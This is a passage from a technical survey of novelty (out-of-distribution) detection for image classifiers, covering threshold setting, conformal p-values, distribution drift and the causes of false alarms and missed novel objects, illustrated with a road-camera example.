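Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, had this problem with slides of mouse liver. Healthy tissue scored much higher than the known kinds of lesion, so a single threshold suited the healthy tissue and flagged 28.08% of known-lesion pixels as novel. They then set a separate threshold for each class the network predicts. This cut the figure to 3.64%, but the share of novel pixels the system took for a known lesion rose from 0.69% to 10.51%. Graf and colleagues consider this trade-off worthwhile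 because known lesions are likely to be more common than novel ones. Some of the change must come from accepting more pixels in general, since the single threshold accepted 98.6% of familiar pixels overall and the separate ones accepted 99.6% in each class.

Conformal p-values give the percentile rule a proof. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied them for detecting outliers. Given n held-out familiar scores, the p-value of a new input x is

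p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at or below S(x)) / (n + 1)

and the detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, it flags an object if at most 49 held-out scores are as low as the object's own. A familiar object then has at most a 5% chance of a flag. The proof requires the new object and the held-out ones to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. Ignoring ties, the new object is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, and the chance that it lands among the lowest 50 is 50/1,000.

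The result holds for any score that the developers fixed without using the held-out objects. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) emphasise in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that it holds even if the score detects novelty poorly. If the scores were random numbers, the result would still hold, but the detector would miss 95% of novel objects. The detector also needs at least 19 held-out objects, because with fewer the smallest possible p-value exceeds 0.05 and it can never flag anything.

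The 5% is an average over all the held-out sets the developers might have drawn, so the actual false novelty rate with their one set may be higher or lower. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) showed this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* with photographs of house numbers. Across 53 separate sets of 10,000 images, the actual rates varied around the 10% target as theory predicts. For n held-out objects and a target rate α, the predicted distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With a 5% target, its standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points for 999 held-out objects and 2.2 points for 99.

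A stricter cut-off can protect a team against a held-out set that is unrepresentative by chance. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves a bound that holds with high probability for the held-out set in use, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for finding the cut-off. With 999 held-out objects, a team that wants 90% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5% should flag an object only if at most 40 held-out scores, instead of 49, are at or below its own.

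Developers who care more about the share of alarms that are false can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. On a standard anomaly dataset, Hennhöfer and colleagues set a 20% limit on the share of alarms that are false. The detector found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false.

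This is harder when novelty is rare. To flag 40 of 10,000 objects with an expected 10% of the flags being false alarms, the detector needs p-values of 0.0004 or less. That takes at least 2,499 held-out objects and a score that is lower for the novel objects than for nearly all the held-out ones. The detector also has to judge the road camera's inputs before a full batch is available, and versions of the procedure that decide one input at a time flag fewer objects.

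### When familiar scores drift

All these rules depend on familiar scores staying as they were in the held-out data. If fog lowers every familiar score by half a standard deviation, a threshold that was 1.645 standard deviations below the mean is now 1.145 below it, and false novelty rises from 5% to about 13%. If the fog lowers novel scores by the same amount, missed novelty falls from 36% to 20% in the example with d = 2, and the AUROC stays at 0.92. A team that tracks only the AUROC would not notice that false novelty had more than doubled.

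*ConformalGuard* (2026) measured such a drift in email. One classifier had a threshold meant to flag 1% of legitimate messages, set on mail from the company Enron, but it flagged 2.1% of legitimate messages from another collection. Graf and colleagues found a similar problem in their liver slides. Some healthy cells hold little glycogen, a stored sugar, and look denser than most of the healthy tissue in the training data. The system flagged some of this healthy tissue as novel.

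If the developers can describe the new conditions, they can correct the p-values by giving more weight to held-out inputs that resemble those conditions. Each input's weight is the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the held-out data. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn that weighting cannot correct for conditions missing from the held-out data, so developers can correct for fog, for example, only if they held out some foggy images.

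A running test can at least detect that something has changed. One version starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it by 0.5/√p for each new p-value, p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, while a p-value of 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. If the p-values behave as they should for familiar inputs, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This bound does not strictly hold when all the p-values come from one fixed held-out set. A rising total also doesn't show what changed, since fog over ordinary traffic and a herd of horses in clear weather would both produce a run of low p-values.

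Another response is to reset the threshold for each batch. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) keep one running average of the features of apparently familiar inputs and another for apparently novel ones, and score each input by its relative distance to the two. For each batch, a standard algorithm picks the cut-off that best divides the scores into two groups, and the method uses that split to update the averages. On ImageNet pictures with heavy blur, noise and simulated weather, the method's AUROC was at least 9 points higher than that of the earlier methods, some of which had dropped to about the level of guessing.

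The method assumes that fog affects familiar and novel inputs alike and that each batch contains both. In the main tests, half of every batch was novel, a much larger share than in normal traffic. The algorithm that picks the cut-off will divide almost any batch in two, including one that contains only cars.

### Rules that use novel examples

To control how often a detector misses novel inputs, developers need novel examples or substitutes for them. They could set the threshold on another dataset that they treat as novel, but Mondal, Xie and colleagues found in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) that a detector's performance can vary greatly with the dataset chosen for tuning.

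Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, use known classes as substitutes for novel ones. They leave out one class at a time, train a network on the others, and find the k in τ = μ − kσ that best balances accuracy on the remaining classes against detection of the one left out. They average these values of k to set the threshold for the first truly novel class. After each novel class arrives, the system finds the k that would have worked best for it, updates the average and learns the class.

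They compared this with a fixed k of 1 on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and CIFAR-10. In the table, familiar accuracy is the share of familiar images that the system accepted and labelled correctly.

| Dataset and number of known classes | Familiar accuracy, fixed k | Familiar accuracy, chosen k | Novel images caught, fixed k | Novel images caught, chosen k |
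|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 | 84.9% | 92.8% | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Fashion MNIST, 8 | 37.4% | 32.1% | 1.0% | 63.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 | 55.0% | 30.2% | 54.9% | 86.1% |

On Fashion MNIST, the fixed rule had become almost useless, and the new rule clearly fixed the problem. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy on familiar classes fell by 25 percentage points, although Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez describe the drop in accuracy as slight. The method also requires training a network for each class left out and storing all the familiar data.

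Future novel classes may not score like the ones left out. For the road camera, leaving out cyclists would show how a network trained on cars and trucks scores a cyclist. That is weak evidence about a horse, because a horse resembles a cyclist more than a cyclist resembles a truck.

Human feedback can put a proven limit on missed novelty. The method in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) starts with a threshold so high that every input goes to an expert. Later, the expert labels every flagged input and a random sample of the accepted ones, 20% in the experiments. Each novel input found in that sample counts five times, to account for the accepted inputs that nobody checked. The system uses these labels to estimate the missed novelty rate at every possible threshold, adds a margin for uncertainty, and picks the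 lowest threshold at which the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.

The proof assumes independent inputs, correct labels and a fixed mix of novel inputs. Under these assumptions, missed novelty stays within the limit at all times, with a probability that the developers choose. Fog that affects only familiar inputs does not break this guarantee, although it sends more of them to the expert. In the experiments, the researchers used a margin tuned by simulation that was narrower than the proof requires, and missed novelty still stayed below 5%.

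The drawback is that the expert must label many inputs before the system accepts any unaided. In simulations, the expert had to label the first 1,770 inputs when 20% were novel, and the first 14,167 when 2.5% were. Both figures work out at about 354 novel inputs, so at 1% novelty the expert would have to label roughly 35,000 inputs.

Yamada and colleagues use the same labels both to move the threshold and to retrain the score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and the energy score as the starting point, their system eventually accepted over 40% more familiar images than one that only moved the threshold, while the share of novel images it missed stayed below 5%. But retraining tailors the score to the kinds of novel input already encountered. When the novel images in one test changed from scenes to unfamiliar objects, the share missed at first exceeded the limit by more than it did with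 the fixed score.

Vishwakarma and colleagues suggest responding cautiously to such a change by returning the threshold to its maximum and sending every input to the expert until enough new labels arrive. A hospital can do this with brain scans, the example they use. A moving car cannot wait for an expert to label each object, so the road camera's developers could label its recordings only after the planner had acted.

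## Why familiar things are flagged

A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar objects flags the other 5%, which are rarely a random sample. A half-hidden cyclist, a boxy off-road car and a cyclist in fog can all get low scores, but for different reasons that need different remedies.

### Missing features

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that scores based on logits work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The reason is that a logit is a weighted sum of features. Many of these features are positive when a particular pattern is in the picture and near zero when it is not. Training gives each class positive weights on the features for patterns that its members usually show.

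Suppose the "cyclist" logit is the sum of four features, which respond to wheels, handlebars, a helmet and pedalling legs, and each adds 1 when its pattern is visible. A cyclist in full view scores 4. A cyclist behind a parked van, with only the helmet and handlebars showing, scores 2. A pushchair also scores 2 if its wheels activate the wheel feature and its handle activates the handlebar feature. The pushchair's hood adds nothing because the network didn't need to learn a feature for it when training on cars, trucks and cyclists.

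Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and first counted how many features were active (had a value above 1) for each image. Images of the six known classes had about 10 active features on average, and images of the other four had about 6.

They then checked which features lower the score, using PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with the objects outlined by annotators. Eight classes, including bicycles, dogs and trains, were known, and seven, including buses, cats and sofas, were novel. They blurred each known object within its outline and recorded how each feature changed. A feature that weakens under the blur must respond at least partly to the object.

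Among the 857 novel images, almost all the variation in the score came from features of this kind with positive weights. In the image that looked most novel, weak values for these features lowered the top logit by 6.2 compared with an average image of the predicted class. Features that count against the class, which are normally weak when its object is present, lowered the logit by another 1.1. All other features together lowered it by less than 0.2.

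Part of the hypothesis follows almost from arithmetic, since a sum of familiar evidence must fall when some of that evidence is missing. The part about the number of active features is less certain. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) notes that some studies found smaller feature values for novel images than for known ones, while another found larger values, with no consistent pattern. It also argues that a network's features contain signs of novelty that are largely lost in the logits because small weights suppress them. On this view, the hypothesis describes logit scores well but not everything the network computes. The hypothesis also explains less about distance scores, which compare all the features at once.

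### What blurring shows about occlusion

If the hypothesis is right, hiding much of a familiar object should make it look novel. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred photographs, treating blur as an extreme form of occlusion. When both known and novel objects were sharp, maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.671 (95% confidence interval 0.642 to 0.700). When only the known objects were blurred, the AUROC fell to 0.540 (0.509 to 0.571), only slightly better than guessing.

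The drop is clearly larger than chance would explain, but it doesn't measure how often the detector flags known objects as novel. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of the sharp known objects would flag about 12% of the blurred ones. The detector was also weak before any blurring, so it had little accuracy to lose.

Blurring an object is an imperfect substitute for hiding part of it behind a parked van. Blur weakens detail across the whole object but leaves the outline intact, so features that respond to the outline may remain. A van hides some parts completely and leaves others sharp. Its own features might also raise the "truck" logit, letting the object pass as a truck without being flagged. A smooth patch with a crisp edge also looks odd in a sharp photograph, so part of the drop in score may come from the changed appearance rather than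 the missing detail. Dietterich and Guyer used only one strength of blur, so the experiment can't show how much of an object can disappear before its score drops sharply.

In *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) studied real occlusion using objects cropped from videos. They measured how often networks and people named the objects correctly, but did not measure how familiar a detector would rate them.

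| | Fully visible | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |
| Best network (a Swin Transformer) | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |

The best network was right about three times in four when more than half of the object was hidden, so a detector that flagged all such objects would discard mostly correct labels. But people's accuracy also fell by about 15 percentage points, so some of the information is gone and some of the flags would be justified.

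Kassaw and colleagues also covered objects with plain boxes, textures, noise and pasted-in objects. Fourteen networks ranked in nearly the same order under these artificial covers as under real occlusion. Developers can reasonably use such covers to compare classifiers, but the result does not extend to blurring, which was not among the covers, or to the number of false alarms.

False alarms from occlusion occur in driving. *ProOOD* (2026) describes a system that predicts what occupies each small block of space around a car. In one failure case, the system correctly flagged the novel objects in the foreground but also flagged heavily hidden parts of the ordinary background. Distance may have a similar effect, since Rabinowitz and colleagues note that smaller versions of an object often have smaller logits. A cyclist far down the road could look novel even when nothing blocks the view.

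### Two familiar labels at once

The boxy off-road car has many familiar features, but confidence is low because they fit two classes. The same can happen when one picture contains two objects. Suppose the camera's software crops a cyclist and the truck behind into one image, and the logits for car, truck and cyclist are 0, 4 and 4. MSP is 0.50, well below the horse's 0.84, although both objects are familiar and in full view.

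Li and colleagues call this label uncertainty, meaning doubt about which known label applies. Confidence scores do not distinguish it from doubt about whether any known label applies. Li and colleagues showed the effect using ImageNet, which gives each photograph a single label, though many show things from several of its 1,000 classes. Human annotators had already listed every label that fits each photograph, so the researchers could pick out the photographs with more than one.

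Li and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet and a much larger one, DINOv2, trained on internet-scale data. Predictions were much less certain for the photographs with several labels than for other familiar photographs. The AUROC for separating these photographs from images of unseen classes was only about 0.6. MSP averages about 0.80 when separating ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same novel images, although that figure comes from a different group of networks.

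Energy and maximum logit should work better, because a second strong class doesn't lower them. In the example, the energy score is 4.70 for the cyclist and truck together and 4.17 for the horse. Yet Li and colleagues found the problem across the logit scores they tried. One likely reason is that objects sharing a picture are smaller or partly cover each other, which weakens both logits. That would be the first cause again, which switching from MSP to energy would not remove.

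### Changed appearance

A covariate shift can lower the score of an object that is fully visible and has only one possible label. This effect is hard to measure because most collections of novel images differ from the familiar ones in source and style as well as class. A detector can do well on them by reacting to style.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky reduced this problem in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking novel images from the larger collection that ImageNet-1K came from. They checked the classes by hand and kept 31,807 images in 637 classes. They then tested whether detectors rank altered pictures of known classes as more familiar than these ordinary photographs of new classes. The table gives the AUROC for five of the nine scores they tested, averaged over 13 networks.

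| Pictures of known classes | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.798 | 0.805 | 0.799 | 0.593 | 0.648 |
| Corrupted photographs (noise, blur and so on) | 0.555 | 0.523 | 0.515 | 0.397 | 0.436 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.480 | 0.404 | 0.389 | 0.369 | 0.378 |
| Sketches | 0.464 | 0.410 | 0.399 | 0.263 | 0.307 |

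Values below 0.5 mean the ranking is reversed. These detectors usually score a sketch of a known object as more novel than a photograph of an object from an unseen class. The two distance scores do worst, probably because any unusual feature value increases the distance, whether or not it is relevant to the predicted class.

A sketch might simply differ more from ImageNet photographs than a photograph of a new class does. To control for this, the researchers grouped renditions and photographs of new classes by their distance from the nearest ImageNet photograph, as measured by a separate network trained without labels on other images. At similar distances, energy and two newer scores still flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes. This supports the claim that detectors react more to appearance than to class. However, the result relies on one network's measure of distance,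 and there is no agreed unit for comparing a change of style with a change of class.

Even a slight change to a familiar image can make it harder to distinguish from novel ones. In one example, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of an ostrich, and the photograph's energy score was higher than those of over 99% of the novel images. Zooming in lowered that share to 83.7%, although the classifier was still 98% confident in the right label.

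They also ran the detectors on networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so every comparison should score about 0.5. Comparisons with new classes did, but the detectors flagged blurred photographs as novel and classified noisy ones as familiar. Some of the reaction to appearance must therefore come from the network's design rather than its training.

Later studies also found that altered appearance harms detection, including in newer models. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine detectors based on CLIP. Adding altered pictures to the test lowered the AUROC of all nine by 4 to 7 percentage points. MCM, for example, fell from 0.743 to 0.688. Lee and colleagues applied 15 kinds of severe corruption to both ImageNet photographs and novel images. AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.728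 for MSP, from 0.759 to 0.378 for nearest neighbours and from 0.806 to 0.263 for Mahalanobis. On CIFAR-100, the same scores fell but stayed above 0.5, so corruption does not always reverse the ranking of familiar and novel images.

Because these two studies also altered the novel images, they show that detection gets worse but not whether detectors react more to appearance or to class. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which only the pictures of known classes were altered in appearance. Maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.613 and MCM had 0.663. These values may be higher than those in the table because the altered pictures included new photographs as well as drawings. Detectors seem to react more to appearance than to class when the change in style is large, but not in every case.

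### When changed appearance deserves a flag

Some of these alarms are useful because the classifier's label is wrong. *ImageNet-OOD* also scores detectors under a second rule, by which they should also flag pictures of known classes that the classifier mislabels. Under this rule, the AUROC of MSP rises from 0.480 to 0.761 for renditions and from 0.464 to 0.768 for sketches, so many of the familiar pictures it flagged were ones the classifier had mislabeled. Mahalanobis improves less, reaching only 0.510 for sketches, so its alarms on sketches are almost useless for judging whether the label is right.

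Like Guérin and colleagues, *TrustLoRA* (2025) favours rejecting inputs from known classes that the classifier mislabels, as well as inputs from new classes. This rule makes novelty depend on the classifier. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes one such proposal, which sorts altered images by the model's own predictions. An image of a cyclist in fog can then count as familiar for one network and novel for another.

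Driving data also support flagging some shifts in conditions. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested detectors on shifts such as fog, night, rain and snow. It also used the detectors to remove unusual images before they reached a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel. Stricter filtering improved segmentation on the remaining images, but a moving car would still have to handle the situations shown in the removed ones.

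Li and colleagues object to using a network's predictions to detect changes that affect only appearance, because developers design and train networks to give the same answer despite such changes. When the change is mild, Li and colleagues would often prefer a classifier that handles it to a detector that reports it. This doesn't settle what to do when the change is severe, as in thick fog.

Separate alarms would help here. Dario and colleagues distinguish three kinds of monitor: one checks whether conditions are within those the system was designed for, another whether the input resembles the training data, and the third whether this particular model is likely to fail. For the road camera, thick fog could trigger the first, and the planner could slow down without treating every road user as an unknown object.

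### Finding the cause in a sample of false alarms

To find the main cause of false alarms, a developer can compare a few hundred of them with a similar number of familiar objects that the detector accepted. For each object, the developer records how much of it is visible, how large it appears, which other objects are in the picture, the weather, the camera and whether the classifier's label was right. If 60% of the false alarms show partly hidden objects, occlusion looks like the main cause, unless 55% of the accepted objects are partly hidden too.

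The logits and a few simple tests then help to separate the causes.

| Cause | Typical logits | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing features | The top logit is unusually low | Score the same object in a frame where it is closer or in full view |
| Two familiar labels | The top two logits are close, and often both high | Cut out or mask each object and score it separately |
| Changed appearance | Top logits are low for most objects under the same conditions | Add similar fog or blur to clear pictures and see whether their scores fall as much |

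The first and third causes can look the same in a single picture, because fog also hides features. Comparing neighbouring frames usually distinguishes them. A cyclist's score recovers once the van no longer blocks the view, while in fog every object's score stays low. Sorting the alarms by time and camera also helps, since a dirty lens or a change in the weather tends to produce many alarms together. Small deliberate changes to the pixels can lower scores too, so an alarm that fits none of the three patterns is worth examining more closely.

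Developers can automate some of this. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats each kind of corruption as a separate family instead of just labelling inputs familiar or novel. The same threshold can also give different error rates in clear and foggy images, so *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) trains a monitor to estimate an object detector's current error rates from one unlabelled image.

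The remedy depends on the cause and on whether the label was right. Another frame may be enough when an object is hidden, and a tighter crop may be enough when two objects are in one picture. If the labels are mostly right in fog, the developers can add foggy pictures to the training data and to the held-out data used to set the threshold. If the labels are mostly wrong, raising fewer alarms would only pass those errors to the planner.

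## Why novel things are accepted

Developers can collect and study false alarms, but accepting a novel object raises no alarm. When the road camera accepts a horse as a cyclist, the mistake stays hidden among thousands of real cyclists unless someone checks the recording. The familiarity hypothesis partly explains such mistakes, since a novel object with enough familiar features gets a high score. The other cause is that the network never learned some of the object's features.

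### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues argue that scores built on a classifier measure the wrong thing. A distance score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, and a confidence score measures how sure the network is about which known label to choose. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution than the training images. Large distances and low confidence often coincide with novel inputs, but nothing in training ensures this. Training only rewards the network for separating its known classes, so the network can discard any information that doesn't help with that.

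To demonstrate this, they trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks), reaching 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. A network can separate cats from airplanes and trucks by features such as fur or legs, which dogs also have. In a plot of the network's features, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

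A different scoring formula would not help much. The network computes its logits from the features, so a dog and a cat with the same features get the same logits and the same value on every logit or distance score. In a second test, a small network trained on cars and trucks was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks.

This case is extreme because it has only three classes, and a network that has to separate 1,000 classes must learn many more features. Detection may therefore still succeed, depending on whether the features learned for one task also happen to reveal the novel object.

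The same reasoning predicts a stranger failure. If every training image is a microscope slide, recognising that a picture is a slide does nothing to separate one tissue from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, divide an input into class features x_y, which determine the label, and domain features x_d, which identify the general kind of picture. They assume that the two are independent and that all training images come from one domain. They then prove that if a representation z keeps what the label requires and nothing more,

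I(x_d; z) = 0

where I is the mutual information, the amount that z reveals about x_d. Such a network can't tell a slide from a picture of something else unless their class features differ. In one of their examples, models trained on medical images had an FPR95 of 53% on handwritten digits.

Real networks do not compress their inputs this completely. A follow-up by Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), *Beyond the Class Subspace*, measured how many directions the features vary in. Differences between the averages of C classes can occupy at most C − 1 directions. On six of eight specialised datasets, including tissue slides and satellite images, the effective number of directions was 0.86 to 1.15 times C, although the network had 2,048 features. The other two datasets, rocks and household waste, have much more variety within each class, and their features varied in many more directions.

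Some of the signal survives outside the main directions, where novel images had larger values than familiar images in 28 of 30 comparisons on the six datasets. But these values are so small that they barely affect the usual scores. Mahalanobis distance should magnify differences in directions in which the data vary little, but engineers often add a constant to the covariance matrix to keep its inverse stable, which limits the magnification.

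A general-purpose network can have the opposite problem. With features from DINOv2, which was not trained to separate the classes in these datasets, a detector missed 1.09% of images from other domains but 81.21% of those from unseen classes in the same domain. The second figure matters more for the road camera, because a horse appears in an otherwise ordinary road scene.

### Missing features and irrelevant ones

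A distance score may miss a novel object because the features do not capture how it differs from known objects, or because the score gives that difference too little weight. Li and colleagues estimated both effects with four networks trained on ImageNet-1k. Their novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, Textures (photographs of surface patterns) and iNaturalist (photographs of wildlife).

Li and colleagues first trained an oracle for each combination of network and novel dataset. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and novel images, labeled as familiar or novel. No real detector has this advantage. If the oracle has an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out images, they attribute the remaining 0.05 to indistinguishable features and call this error irreducible. That term is slightly too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, and a curved one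 might separate more images. Still, on the harder datasets even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly.

They then gave the Mahalanobis score some of the same help. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which features vary most. They applied it to familiar and novel features together and kept the leading 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the highest AUROC. The improvement over using all the features is the error from irrelevant features, and it averaged more than 10 percentage points. For the two vision transformers, this error accounted for nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

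Irrelevant features make a distance worse at separating novel objects from familiar ones. Suppose that all features are independent with a variance of 1, and that novel objects differ from familiar ones by an average of three standard deviations in a single feature. The squared distance from the familiar mean, using that feature alone, gives an AUROC of 0.97. Adding 99 features in which the two groups do not differ reduces it to about 0.67, and adding 999 reduces it to about 0.56. The difference in the useful feature is unchanged, but random variation in the others obscures it.

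Keeping only the useful features is difficult because which features are useful depends on what the novel objects are. For one vision transformer, Li and colleagues chose the 32 directions that best separated ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Using only these directions improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of Textures and iNaturalist much worse. Similarly, a feature that responds to four legs would help the road camera detect horses but not mattresses.

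Familiar data show how much each feature normally varies but not which feature the next novel object will change, so they cannot determine which features a detector should rely on. The relative Mahalanobis score is designed to cancel irrelevant variation using familiar data alone. On ImageNet-OOD it improved detection for the ResNets, but for the vision transformers it performed about the same as the plain Mahalanobis score or worse.

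### High confidence in a wrong label

Confidence scores also miss most novel images in hard tests. Across 14 networks and the same three novel datasets, with ImageNet-1k as the familiar data, MSP had an average FPR95 of 66.5%. Maximum logit, energy and a fourth confidence score also averaged over 60%. Larger networks accepted fewer novel images, but still many. With MSP, a ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of ImageNet-OOD and 66.2% of Textures, while the largest DINOv2 network accepted 56.2% and 48.0%.

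The striped patterns that the logit scores failed to separate from familiar photographs come from the Textures dataset. The ResNet-50 gave many of them very high confidence, and the spread of its confidence on stripes looked the same as on familiar photographs. One plausible reason is that stripes are strong evidence for a familiar class such as "zebra", and training never required the network to learn that a zebra also has a body.

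Unfamiliar examples of known classes can cause the same overconfidence. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, trained a network to label the gender of people aged 18 to 59 from photographs of their faces. Among predictions made with at least 99% confidence, errors were 12 times as common for people outside that age range. Li and Hoiem suggest that training controls the network's probabilities only where there are training examples, and that elsewhere they can take any value, including one near 100%. This explanation would also apply to new classes, which the experiment did not test.

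### How closeness to a known class matters

*From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for novel classes so similar to known ones that a network confuses them with high confidence. The researchers measured similarity by biological classification. They trained their networks on about 210,000 photographs of 745 bird species, starting from random weights so that the networks could not have seen the novel species in earlier training.

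They then counted the levels, or "hops", up the classification from a novel species to the first group it shares with a species from training. Two species in the same genus are one hop apart, and two in the same family but different genera are two hops apart. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit.

| Hops | Smallest group shared with a familiar species | Novel species tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
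| 1 | Genus | 297 | 0.680 |
| 2 | Family | 180 | above 0.760 |
| 3 | Order | 170 | above 0.774 |
| 4 | Class (birds) | 94 | above 0.732 |

The last three values are lower limits for the network that learned species. They come from networks that learned only genera, families or orders, and the species network did better at each of these distances.

For insects, with 1,501 familiar species, the AUROC at one hop was 0.753. If the familiar and novel scores followed normal curves of equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar photographs would miss about 84% of the novel birds and 75% of the novel insects at one hop. The bird network also identified fewer familiar photographs correctly (67.4%, against 82.9% for insects), which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

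At five or more hops, the novel species are not birds. Detection kept improving up to six hops, then got worse at seven, where the novel species are plants and fungi. Lang and colleagues suggest that plants often appear behind the birds in training photographs, so the network has already seen them many times. Taxonomic distance is therefore only a rough guide to how familiar something looks.

The supplement to *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) shows eight of the worst mistakes at one hop. The network's confidence in the wrong species ranged from 0.63 to 1.00, and non-experts would struggle to tell the birds apart. A stricter threshold would help little in such cases, because it would also have to reject nearly every familiar bird.

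The species network's advantage also supports the argument about discarded features. A network that only has to name a bird's order can ignore details that separate species, and those details helped even when the novel bird belonged to an unseen order. Lang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that networks that classify known classes more accurately also tend to detect novelty better. The two explanations are compatible, since learning more detail could improve both accuracy and novelty detection. If the result carries over from birds to road users, a network trained to separate motorcycles, scooters and bicycles might detect a horse better than one with a single "cyclist" class.

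### A familiar object in the same picture

A novel object can also be accepted because something familiar is next to it. The mattress on the road had an energy score of 2.01 on its own. If the software puts the mattress and a passing cyclist in the same crop, and the logits for car, truck and cyclist are 1, −1 and 4, the energy score rises to 4.05 and MSP is 0.95. Both scores are high because the crop contains a cyclist, so they don't indicate whether the mattress is familiar.

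Perception systems can accept novel things because a part of the picture that matches no class does not lower the logit scores. Distance scores can fail in a similar way if the network averages its features over the whole picture, because a large familiar object then dominates the average.

*Unknown-Aware Object Detection* (2022) argues for scoring each object separately, because a single score for a whole image is ambiguous when only part of the image is novel. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) also describes this approach as more suitable for real systems, though harder. The argument is based on how the scores work, not on a measurement of how often a whole-image score hides a novel object.

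Scoring objects separately works only if the software first finds each object. Software that has learned to pick out only cars, trucks and cyclists may miss the mattress, leaving the detector nothing to score. Several familiar labels in one picture also don't show that the picture is familiar. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes pictures as highly ambiguous between familiar and novel when they have several predicted classes in a combination known from training.

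### One unfamiliar concept, many labels

A group of images can show that something is novel when a single image does not. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, gave two ImageNet networks 100 microscope images and 100 images of rangoli, a South Asian art form of geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class, and the networks spread their labels over many unrelated classes.

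| Images | Share with the most common label, ResNet-50 | Share with the most common label, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Microscope images | 15% | 12% |
| Rangoli | 22% | 14% |

The five most common labels covered 37% to 63% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 89% to 99% for cats, dogs and cars. Ponde and colleagues merged breeds of cat and dog and types of car into broader groups, which probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat. They describe their findings as indicative because the samples were small.

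The network gives a single rangoli picture one label, possibly with high confidence, and that label doesn't show how the network would label the next rangoli. Scatter in the labels is visible only to someone who has several pictures and a reason to think they show the same kind of thing. Developers reviewing recordings could look for it by grouping similar-looking objects and checking whether their labels agree. The planner can't wait for such a group, and successive frames of one horse are a poor substitute because they look so alike that the network may repeat the same mistake in each.

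Some novel classes receive mostly one label. The dogs in the three-class experiment had nearly the same features as cats, so the network would label most of them "cat", and a check for scattered labels would not flag them. Such a check is therefore likely to work best for things unlike any known class, and worst for those whose features nearly match one.

### Deliberate changes to the picture

The errors described so far happen without anyone trying to cause them. Enevoldsen and colleagues studied small pixel changes designed to mislead the detector, which can make a novel image look familiar or a familiar one look novel. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted that making a novel image look familiar would be very easy, because it only requires raising one logit, while making a familiar image look novel may require lowering many.

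The researchers used TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, with 20 familiar classes and 180 novel ones. On the unaltered images, the maximum logit separated familiar from novel with an AUROC of 0.83. The researchers compared two hypothetical attackers with full access to the network, one who knows whether each image is familiar or novel and one who does not.

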